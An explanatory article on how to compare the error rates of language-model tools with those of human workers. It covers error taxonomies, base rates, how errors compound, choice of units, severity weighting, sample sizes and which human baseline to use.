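# Error rates of language models and of human workers: how to compare them fairly, and which error-management practices carry over

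## What counts as an error, and how often people make them

An error at work is an output or action that departs from what the task required, by some stated standard. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Psychologists and engineers have studied human error for more than a century, in fields as different as writing, algebra, aviation and nuclear power. Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text, now draft contracts, write code, extract figures from documents and give advice, and they also make errors. An organisation that uses one has to decide whether its error rate is acceptable and how to catch the errors before they do harm. The usual comparison is with the people who did the work before, which requires a definition of error that covers both and some idea of how often people make errors.

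A court filing from April 2026 contained errors from both AI and manual work. Lawyers at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell had asked a US bankruptcy court for emergency relief on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing counsel told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) conceded that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", the common name for fabrications, which are specific content presented as fact with no basis in any source. The firm attributed other errors in the motion wholly or partly to manual work. It also rechecked its companion filings and found a citation that confused section 1517(d) of the Bankruptcy Code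 with Bankruptcy Rule 6004(h), an error it did not believe AI had caused. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) put the total at roughly 40 corrections.

The drafter confused two real provisions and cited the wrong one, whereas the invented case has no correct version to replace it. To the judge, both are false statements about the law, and a simple tally would count each as one error. Whether they are the same kind of error depends on whether we classify errors by what appears on the page or by what caused it. Classifying the invented case by its cause requires some knowledge of how a language model writes.

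### How a language model produces text

An LLM handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it, adjusting billions of numerical parameters to improve the predictions. Further training on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions makes the model better at following instructions and working through problems in steps. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice often involves some randomness, the same question can produce different answers.

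What the model has learned about law or medicine is stored in its parameters and affects the output through the probabilities. No step in this loop looks up facts in a table. The most likely sequence of names and numbers is usually the true citation for a much-cited case, but for an obscure one the same steps still produce text that looks like a citation and may be false.

An LLM tool is a product that uses such a model to produce work, with other software around the loop. The vendor writes standing instructions. Retrieval software may search a legal database or a company's files and add the passages it finds to the model's input. The model may also be able to run code, use a calculator or query a search engine, and some products check citations in a second pass. Each addition removes some errors and makes others possible. The search can return the wrong document, the model can misquote the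 right one, or the instructions can omit a condition that mattered. The error rate of a model alone is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a product that uses it.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The best-known division of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces his 1990 definition, which covers any planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason sorts these failures by intention. If the person had no prior intention to act, the event was an automatism, which Reason does not count as an error. If the person had an intention but the actions did not go as planned, the result is a slip or a lapse. If the actions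 went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the person made a mistake. In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), Reason likewise distinguished failures of execution from failures of planning, and held that the two need different methods of risk management.

Some of Reason's examples come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, which is a failure of memory. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know that kidney disease calls for one has made a knowledge-based mistake.

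Errors like these follow patterns. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of strong habit, in which a person carries out a familiar routine instead of the one they intended. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. Reason concludes from such cases that when attention, memory or knowledge falls short of what a task needs, people default to a response that is frequent, familiar and appropriate to the context.

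HSE, the British safety regulator, distinguishes errors, which are actions or decisions the person did not intend, from violations, which are deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, draws a similar distinction in *Thinking is Bad* (2008). He treats most errors as blameless products of human memory and cognition, and reserves blame for violations, fraud, flattering assumptions and taking on work without the expertise for it.

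The line between errors and violations is less clear in practice. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) exclude malevolent acts from their definition of error but include cases where an operator knowingly departs from a procedure, believing another way is better. A lawyer who skips the citation check because the tool has been right all month would be committing a violation by HSE's definition and an intentional error by Swain and Guttmann's. Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its lawyers had not followed its policies on AI, which could mean that they forgot the policies, did not know them or decided to save time.

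### Which categories fit a model

Taken literally, Reason's first question would make all of a model's false outputs automatisms rather than errors, because a model has no intention in the ordinary sense before it produces a token. That classification is of little use to an organisation that has to answer for the output. On a looser reading, the user's instruction is the intention, and the task is to find where the work departed from it. This works well in some cases and badly in others.

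Suppose an LLM tool, rather than a physician, writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A slip is a departure from one's own correct plan, so the figure alone is not enough to classify the error. Many current models write out their working before they answer. The error can fairly be called a slip if the working arrives at 0.5 and the final answer is 5, but "mistake" is the better term if the working also arrives at 5. Either label is provisional, because the written working may not be a complete record of the computation behind the answer.

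Suppose the tool is asked for a dose for a patient with kidney disease and returns the standard adult dose. Reason's rule about defaulting to the frequent and familiar describes this output about as well as it describes the bus driver. But Reason was writing about people, and similar outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The driver knew what he was driving but briefly forgot; at the inquest he explained that it "was not in my mind". For the model, the right dose may never have been the more likely continuation.

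Invented cases fit Reason's categories worst of all. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in New York had to separate fabricated citations from other errors. The judge counted as fabricated only citations to cases that nobody could find by name, or that were not at the stated location and had nothing to do with the point at issue. This excluded wrong page numbers, wrong case names and real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised. The judge thought the fabricated citations could plausibly have come only from a person who knowingly made them up or from an AI system. The lawyer had blamed typographical errors and misread secondary sources, among other things, but the judge found that this made no sense and imposed a $2,500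 sanction. When a person cites a wholly invented authority, then, it points to deceit, which belongs with violations. A model can produce one without any deceit, and none of Reason's categories was made for that.

Other errors could have come from either a person or a language model. One correction in the Sullivan & Cromwell schedule concerns an Amnesty International report on scam compounds in Cambodia. The declaration gave the main title correctly but gave the subtitle as "Forced Online Scam Labour in Cambodia" instead of "Slavery, Human Trafficking and Torture in Cambodia's Scamming Compounds". The firm did not believe that AI had caused any error in that document, and Above the Law treated the correction as ordinary human error. That may well be right, since an associate citing from memory could easily write such a subtitle, but a language model could too. In 2008, Panko raised the same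 difficulty about purely human work. He argued that Reason's categories suit a researcher who watches someone work, and that anyone who applies them to a finished spreadsheet should first show that different raters classify the errors the same way.

Swain and Guttmann avoid the problem by defining an error as any action outside the limits of tolerable performance that the system sets, with no implication of fault. They sort errors by what happened: the person omitted a step, performed it incorrectly, added something that did not belong, did things out of order, or acted too early or too late. A checker can apply most of these categories to a finished document without knowing who or what wrote it. The swapped provision is a step done incorrectly, and the invented case is an addition that did not belong.

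This makes it possible to count human and model errors on one scale, though imperfectly. Swain and Guttmann considered unwanted additions the weakest part of their own method, because nobody can anticipate them all and their probabilities are very uncertain. Omissions can be counted against a finite list of required steps, but there is no such list for additions, since a language model can add a plausible falsehood almost anywhere in its text.

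### Base error rates

The denominators are easier to find for ordinary human errors, and researchers have been collecting them for decades. A base error rate is the long-run number of errors people make per 100 actions of a given kind. Panko (2016) recounts in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that in the 1980s researchers in different fields found nearly identical rates for tasks of similar cognitive complexity. For simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a sentence, doing a calculation or writing a program statement, the rate is usually between 1% and 5%. His evidence comes mostly from software, where companies have long recorded the errors their inspections find.

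| Data | Unit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 industrial code inspections (published 1993) | line of code | 1.9% |
| US National Software Quality Experiment (1994) | line of code | 2.0% |
| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems (2006) | line of code | 3.2% |
| AT&T, 2.5 million lines over eight software releases (1986) | line of code | 3.7% |
| 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone | spreadsheet cell | 3.9% |

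The best reason to trust these numbers is that they agree across such different settings. The rate was 3.7% for a telephone company's programmers and 3.9% for people building a spreadsheet in a laboratory, though the two groups have little in common except the size of the mental step. The highest rate in the table is only about twice the lowest.

Error rates depend on the size of the step. Panko's 2008 paper gives an error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions, such as typing a word or pointing to a cell, and 2% to 5% for what Panko calls complex thoughts, meaning a sentence, a formula or a line of code. The 1% to 5% range therefore does not apply to keystrokes. It was also not meant to cover diagnosing a rare disease or judging whether a precedent applies, and it does not describe whole documents, because small error rates compound over many steps.

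The mix of errors also varies with the task. In one spreadsheet experiment that Panko reports, 45% of the errors were in logic, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions, where the person left out something the task required. In another, omissions rose to 53%, an increase Panko attributes to the wording of the task, which gave people too many numbers to hold in mind. The error rate also depends on what researchers count. When nine highly experienced developers built 27 spreadsheets for a 1987 study, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors without counting omissions, and 63% did when omissions were counted.

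### Adjusting for stress and inexperience

Human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how often people will fail at safety-critical tasks, starts from a similar ratio. Swain and Guttmann call it the human error probability: how often people made a particular error, as a share of the occasions on which they could have made it. The analyst takes a nominal value for the task and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. The final version of the handbook, from 1983, contains multipliers for stress and skill, and Panko reproduces these:

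| Stress | Type of task | Skilled worker | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | step-by-step | ×2 | ×2 |
| Very low | dynamic | ×2 | ×2 |
| Optimum | step-by-step | ×1 | ×1 |
| Optimum | dynamic | ×1 | ×2 |
| Moderately high | step-by-step | ×2 | ×4 |
| Moderately high | dynamic | ×5 | ×10 |

A step-by-step task follows a formal procedure, while a dynamic one requires diagnosis, decisions and keeping track of several things at once. If a dynamic task has a nominal error probability of 1.2%, the estimate for a novice under optimum stress is 2.4%. Under moderately high stress, it rises to 6% for a skilled worker and 12% for a novice. Later methods keep the same structure. SPAR-H, which Boring and Blackman describe as widely used by industry and regulators, has separate nominal rates for thinking and for acting, which are multiplied by eight factors.

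In this table, novices make errors at most twice as often as skilled workers. The handbook counts anyone with less than six months in the task as a novice, and error rates do not fall appreciably after that. Panko notes that other comparisons of experienced and inexperienced people also commonly find a ratio of about two to one. Experience improves many other aspects of performance, but experienced people still make errors. In the 1987 study, all nine experienced developers made at least one. Stress has a larger effect than inexperience in the table. It multiplies the skilled worker's error rate on a dynamic task by five, so a human error rate is incomplete without a description of the working conditions.

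The multipliers are rough. The 1980 draft of the handbook allows its probabilities to come from either statistical estimates or expert judgement. A typical entry is 0.01 with bounds of 0.002 and 0.02, a tenfold spread, and Swain and Guttmann put the chance that the true value lies outside such bounds at about 10%. They thought the numbers adequate for ranking plant designs and procedures and for gross comparisons between plants. Applying them to office work in a law firm or a hospital goes beyond those uses.

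### Old data, laboratory tasks and errors nobody found

Panko's figures also have weaknesses. The software data appeared between 1986 and 2006, and programmers' tools have changed a lot since then. The spreadsheet average comes from laboratory exercises. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes one in which business students read a paragraph about a maker of microwave slow cookers and built a two-year income statement from it. Such an exercise leaves out the colleagues, deadlines and incomplete data of a real office. Its one advantage over field data is that the researcher knows the correct answer and can find every error.

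Inspectors of spreadsheets in actual use have no answer key, so they can count only the errors they notice. Panko compares several such inspections. Those that took roughly a person-week per spreadsheet found errors in 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% of cells. One that averaged 3.25 hours per spreadsheet found errors in 0.9%, and one that used only analysis software found them in 0.4%. The spreadsheets were different, so effort may not explain the whole spread, but the pattern is consistent with effort explaining most of it. Panko thinks the true rates were higher than even the thorough inspections suggest.

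People's own impressions are an even worse source of error rates. In the slow-cooker exercise, students working alone estimated an 18% chance, on average, that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When the experimenters later showed one class the results and asked who believed they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands. If an organisation takes its human error rate from complaints and staff recollection but checks a new LLM tool's output line by line, it will be comparing the human errors that people noticed with nearly all the errors the tool made.

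## Errors per what: units, volume and severity

Even if an organisation checks its staff and an LLM tool equally thoroughly, it can compare their error rates only if both use the same unit. Suppose two teams write reports containing 200 factual claims each, and both report a 3% error rate. One team counts the claims that are wrong, so its reports average six errors each. The other counts the reports that contain any error, so 97% of its reports have none.

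The error rate per cell in spreadsheets can be far lower than the rate per spreadsheet. In the laboratory studies described above, people working alone made errors in 3.9% of cells. Panko also collected 85 intensive inspections of spreadsheets in real use, most of them by commercial auditing firms that spent several days on each file. They found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. If a vendor compared its tool's error rate per cell with the human rate per spreadsheet, a tool no better than people would look 24 times better.

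The right unit for an error rate depends on how much of the work one error spoils. If a spreadsheet is used only for its total, one wrong cell can ruin it, so the rate per spreadsheet matters most. People look up entries in a staff directory one at a time, so the rate per entry is more useful there.

### How small rates compound

A formula connects the rate per step to the rate per document. Let p be the chance of an error at each step, so that the chance of getting a step right is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is whatever remains:

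1 − (1 − p)^n

If producing a document takes 100 steps and each step has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 63%, because (0.99)^100 is about 0.37. The average is one error per document, but 37% of documents have none and some have two or three.

| Error rate per step | At least one error in 25 steps | At least one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
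| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |

Panko draws the same curves for spreadsheets in which 25 or 100 cells feed into one another. He thinks even a tenth of the usual human error rate would leave more risk than any company would accept.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the formula in reverse to find how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level. At an error rate of 1% per step, that chance drops below one half after 69 steps, and at 0.1%, after 693. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks small on a test of single steps, but it means a model can probably finish a task ten times as long without error.

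### When errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that nobody repairs an error later. Real work often violates these assumptions, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the calculated one.

One error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step. But by the 15th turn, even the best performer in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the less accurate the later turns became. Models that write out their working before they answer did not show this effect.

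Errors can also bunch together. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of linked requests to simulated online services. The models passed 93% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. Multiplying the pass rates for the separate subtasks predicts success on 41% of 20-subtask chains, but the models passed 74%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, so some errors did not count. The rest probably reflects bunching, since a model that could handle the early parts of a simulated service could usually handle its later parts too.

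When errors cluster, fewer documents contain one, even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If 1% of the claims are wrong in 100 documents of 100 claims each, there are 100 errors in all. About 63 documents will contain at least one error if the errors are independent, but only ten will if the errors come ten to a document. Errors also cluster when a person copies one wrong formula down a spreadsheet column, so that a single mistake makes a hundred cells wrong. In both document cases, the average is one error per document, which is the number of claims per document (n) times the error rate per claim (p). Averages add up whether or not the errors are linked, so the average is a safer figure than the 63% when nobody has tested for independence.

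Repair lowers the final error rate if someone notices the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs by groups of agents, which are LLM tools that carry out a series of actions on their own. The error behind the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

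*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. In the alternative it describes, which is no more comforting, long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. Organisations should therefore measure the error rate on whole tasks directly where possible, and keep the formula for rough estimates.

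A rate per task also depends on how many attempts the tool gets. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model, passed 69% of single attempts but passed all five attempts on only 42% of tasks. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks passed at least once in five ranged from 85% to 92%, while the share passed every time ranged from 42% to 86%. Counting a task as passed if any attempt succeeds suits a writer who can recognise a bad draft and ask for another, but not a tool that sends payments, because its failed attempts have consequences too.

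### Lower rates, more errors

The number of errors an organisation has to deal with depends on its output as well as its error rate. Suppose a clerk writes 100 letters a month and 3% contain an error. With an LLM tool, the clerk writes 200 and 2% contain an error. Each customer is now a third less likely to get a bad letter, but the number of bad letters has risen from three to four a month, which gives the complaints department more work. The total rises whenever output is multiplied by more than the old error rate divided by the new one, which is 1.5 here.

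Something similar happened at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues or software usually review before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compares each developer's output before and after they adopted AI coding tools.

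At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the researchers estimate that a developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests a month as before and changed about 2.2 times as many lines. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, rose 1.4 times. Pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6 times. Dividing these estimates by one another gives a different verdict for each unit:

| Unit | Reverts | Bug fixes |
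|---|---|---|
| Per line changed | down about 35% | up about 15% |
| Per pull request | down about 20% | up about 45% |
| Per developer per month | up about 40% | up about 160% |

Work done with AI had fewer reverts per line and per change but more per month, and it had more bug fixes in every unit. A revert shows only that somebody noticed a problem and chose to undo the change, and a fix may repair a defect that is years old, so neither measure is a count of defects. He and colleagues also adjusted for how busy developers were and found that those developers were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change.

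The tools may not have caused the monthly rise either. Developers chose when to start using them, and much else changed at the company over those two years. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same calendar month, the increase in reverts on adopting AI fell from about 26% to about 6%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Other companies may have fared worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than individual output, so the error rate rose along with the volume.

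### Code by people and by models, per function and per line

He and colleagues compared developers with and without AI tools. A more direct comparison sets human code beside a model's code for the same job. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions from open-source projects, a function being a named block of code that performs one job. They had three AI models write each function afresh from its description, then ran software that flags suspicious patterns in code without executing it. Dividing their totals for people and for the OpenAI models by the number of functions, and then by average length, gives these rates:

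| Language | Author | Defects per function | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | People | 1.50 | 118 |
| Python | ChatGPT | 0.65 | 95 |
| Java | People | 0.91 | 65 |
| Java | ChatGPT | 0.73 | 81 |
| C | People | 0.80 | 30 |
| C | gpt-oss-20B | 0.68 | 47 |

The models' code had fewer defects per function than human code in all three languages. It had more defects per line in Java and C because the models' functions were much shorter. ChatGPT's Java functions averaged 9 lines, and the human ones averaged 14. The share of Java functions with at least one defect was nearly the same, at 34% for people and 35% for ChatGPT.

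Python is the exception only because of a single rule, which flags the use of parts of a program that programmers conventionally leave alone. Nearly half of the human defects in Python were violations of this rule, and Improta and colleagues note that such use is often deliberate. Dropping the rule for both leaves about 62 defects per 1,000 lines in human code and about 92 in ChatGPT's.

The ChatGPT model in this study was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, and many of the defects are breaches of good practice that would never make a program fail. The table is therefore not a guide to current tools. But the reversal comes from arithmetic, so it can occur with any model that writes shorter code than people do.

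One remedy is to match for length. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that programmers had labelled AI-generated with older human code of similar length from the same project. The AI code had fewer warnings per 1,000 lines (10.0 against 13.6), though the most serious warnings were about equally common. Programmers had already selected and edited this code, so the result describes people and models working together. A defect rate needs a time window as well as a unit, because changes involving AI code were slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix over the following 90 days, although there was little difference after a week.

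The choice of unit can change which tools a study covers. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex produced more pull requests than any other agent but hardly appeared in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The reverse was true for Claude Code. Defects per pull request and defects per commit could therefore describe the work of different tools.

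### Errors that leave nothing to count

A function may be short because something is missing. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling, input checks and unusual cases, though they infer this from the size of the code and did not test for it. Software that looks for suspicious patterns seldom detects a missing safeguard. DeepSeek-Coder, another model in the study, wrote nothing at all for 19,612 of the 285,249 Python functions. An empty answer contains no defects, so if a study simply divided defects by functions, these failures would lower the model's defect rate. Improta and colleagues report them separately.

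Prose has the same problem. Suppose a summary should contain 20 facts, and an LLM tool states ten of them, all correctly. Its error rate is zero per claim made and 50% per fact required. The second rate can be calculated only if somebody lists the required facts, preferably before seeing the model's or the human worker's output. Without such a list, even careful inspectors tend to miss omissions. Panko warns that inspectors find very few omissions, especially when the person who left something out had misunderstood the situation.

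Refusals can also be left out of the denominator. Wan and colleagues excluded one further model from their ranking because a safety filter had declined 88% of its runs. The model passed 91% of the runs that the filter allowed, so its failure rate was 9% of permitted runs but 89% of all runs if refusals count as failures.

### Weighing errors by harm

To weigh errors instead of merely counting them, we need the severity of each type, meaning the harm it would do if nobody corrected it. Expected harm is the sum, over all types of error, of frequency times severity:

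expected harm = f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + … + fₖ × sₖ

Here f is how often each type of error occurs in a given amount of work, and s is its severity. The following figures are made up, and a wrong page number has a severity of 1.

| Type of error | Severity | People, per 100 filings | LLM tool, per 100 filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page number | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Misquoted provision | 10 | 10 | 5 |
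| Invented case | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total errors** | | **70** | **26** |
| **Expected harm** | | **160** | **270** |

The tool makes little more than a third as many errors but does more expected harm, most of it from a single invented case. This result depends on scoring that case at 200, which a critic could easily dispute. The severity at which the two sides would be equal is more informative. The tool's other errors add up to 70, so that severity is 90. Anyone who thinks an invented case is more than 90 times as bad as a wrong page number should prefer the people's work.

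The same calculation can be applied to data from Improta and colleagues, who counted security weaknesses separately from other defects. In Python, ChatGPT's code had 244,137 fewer defects than the human code but 14,357 more security findings. If a security finding is on average more than 17 times as harmful as an ordinary defect, ChatGPT's code did more harm. In Java the threshold is only about 2.3 times. In C, ChatGPT's code had fewer of both, so it would not be more harmful under any weighting.

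People disagree about how much weight each kind of error should get. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 university students to rate picture descriptions that each contained one error. The students judged a wrong gender most severely, followed by a wrong clothing colour. In the earlier experiment on which the study was modelled, colour errors had received the worst ratings. GPT-4o rated the same descriptions and also judged gender errors most severely, but it treated a wrong colour about as leniently as a wrong age. The ratings measured quality rather than harm, but they suggest that a severity score depends partly on who gives it. An organisation that sets its weights before seeing the results at least avoids choosing them to get a preferred answer.

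### How many items a comparison needs

Small differences between low rates are hard to measure. Suppose one side's true error rate is 2% and the other's is 3%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of items needed on each side is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

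where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is about 3,800. Somebody has to check that many items for the people and as many again for the tool.

| Items checked per side | Smallest rate reliably distinguishable from 2% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 8% |
| 500 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.2% |
| 3,800 | 3% |

Smaller studies can still establish large differences, since about 60 items per side are enough to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 30%. They can also reveal unexpected kinds of error. But a study of 200 items per side that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the tool is as good as the people, because it would probably miss a doubling of the error rate. A tool that makes two errors in 100 items could have a true error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

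These figures hold only if the items are independent, and claims from one document usually aren't. Wan and colleagues ran their longest chains 1,045 times, but in only eleven simulated environments. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 73%, but its 90% confidence interval was 46% to 91% and overlapped with every other model's. Treating the runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be. Similarly, 3,800 claims from 38 long reports provide much less evidence than one claim from each of 3,800 reports.

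Rare, severe errors are the hardest to measure, although they can dominate expected harm. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 items per side. Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence that they are rare. If 3% of documents contained an invented case, a sample of 100 would still include none about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would require checking about 3,000 documents and finding no invented cases.

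## Which people to compare with, and under what conditions

Even a sample of several thousand letters shows only the error rate of the people who wrote them. A human baseline is the performance of specified people on the same task, measured for comparison with the tool. The people need to be specified because, in the reliability tables described earlier, novices make up to twice as many errors as skilled workers. If skilled clerks make an error in 2% of letters and new clerks in 4%, a tool that makes an error in 3% is worse than the skilled clerks and better than the new ones.

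There are four obvious candidates, and each answers a different question.

| Human baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A novice | Is the tool better than an untrained person, such as a tenant writing their own appeal? |
| The worker who now does the job | Would this step produce more or fewer errors if the tool took it over? |
| A top expert | Is the tool better than the best people? |
| A team with its usual review | Would more or fewer errors reach the customer if the tool took over the whole process? |

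### Starting from the decision

An organisation thinking of replacing people with a tool should compare it with the process that would otherwise do the work. Suppose a junior lawyer drafts contracts and a senior lawyer checks them. If the firm wants the tool to write the drafts and the senior lawyer to keep checking them, it should compare the tool's drafts with the junior's after the senior has checked both. If it wants to send out the tool's drafts unchecked, it should still compare them with the junior's checked drafts, because those are what clients get now. If the junior is going to use the tool, the firm should compare juniors who have it with juniors who don't.

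Sometimes nobody would do the work if a language model didn't. A charity with a thousand untranslated letters and no translator needs to know whether a translation with some errors is better than none, which depends on how severe the errors are and how much harm waiting does. Learning that a professional would make fewer errors than the model is of little use to the charity.

The top expert is seldom the right baseline for an employer, since most organisations can't spare one for routine work. But that comparison is appropriate for testing a vendor's claim that a product is better than any human, or for cases that would have gone to that expert.

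Workers' normal process also includes passing difficult cases to someone else. If clerks refer the hardest tenth of claims to a specialist, their error rate covers only the easier nine-tenths. A tool that handles every claim could have a higher overall error rate than the clerks and still make fewer errors on the claims they keep. A test that forbids referral creates the opposite problem, because people have to answer questions they would pass on at work.

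### Drafts and checked work

A common mistake is to compare a tool's raw draft with human work that somebody has already checked. In the invented figures below, the same reviewer checks every draft and catches 60% of the errors.

| Who writes the draft | Error rate in the draft | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 2% |
| Tool A | 3% | 1.2% |
| Tool B | 6% | 2.4% |

A sceptic who compared Tool A's drafts (3%) with the people's finished work (2%) could reject a tool that is better at both stages. Tool B is worse at both stages, but its vendor could make it look better by comparing its reviewed output (2.4%) with the people's drafts (5%). The last column assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors whoever made them, which may well be false. Tool A's finished work is better than the people's only if the reviewer catches more than a third of the tool's errors.

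The code comparison by Improta and colleagues probably has the first kind of mismatch. The human functions came from published open-source projects, where other programmers often review code and repair it over time, while the models' versions were first drafts. Mao and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing human and model code that had reached a project.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a draft, because people reread and correct their work before handing it over, and some LLM tools run a second pass over their own output. The natural choice is the version that the worker or the tool would give to the next person in the process.

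### Performance and competence

Even with the right people, a test can favour one side. Psychologists have long faced this problem when comparing infants with adults, or animals with people. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies their solution to machines, mainly in image recognition, by separating what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but had a lapse of attention or memory, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

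To find out which explanation is right, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared for longer, as though surprised. Other researchers suspected that chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they taught one sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their ability to learn language.

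Firestone draws three guidelines from such work. The first is to place human-like limits on machines. For example, human vision is sharp only at the centre, while an image model may receive a picture that is equally sharp all over. The second is to place machine-like limits on people. Image models often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so people who may answer in any words they like are doing a different task. The third is what he calls "species-specific" task alignment, which means giving people and machines versions of the task that let them show what they can do, even if the versions differ.

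Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, turned these ideas into advice for machine-learning researchers, who often treat the human side of a comparison as an afterthought. They mention a study which reported that an image classifier had exceeded human performance after testing one person. Their framework has three principles:

1. Design the test around the differences between people and algorithms. People forget and get tired, but they also bring outside knowledge that the algorithm lacks.
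2. Give both sides the same items, or at least items of the same type and difficulty.
3. Run the human half as a proper psychology study. This means piloting the task, recruiting enough suitable people from outside the research team, varying the order of items and reporting how much the participants differ from one another.

An employer could object that customers are affected by workers' performance, whatever their underlying competence. If clerks make more errors at the end of a long shift, those errors reach customers, and a trial with generous breaks would make the clerks look better than they are. The objection is fair, but Firestone is asking whether machines process information as people do, which he separates from the engineering goal of building them. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to avoid needless fatigue, but they accept that fatigue belongs in the test when the question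 is whether machines do better at tiring work. They also suggest leaving out items that people would find too hard or frustrating, but an employer should be wary of doing so if such items turn up in the job.

Competence matters once the organisation can change the conditions. Suppose a tool misreads 8% of invoices. A better scanner may solve the problem if the tool reads clean copies almost perfectly, but it would be a waste of money if the tool misreads clean copies just as often. Similarly, if clerks confuse two customers because their software shows both records on one screen, it would be worth changing the screen before replacing the clerks.

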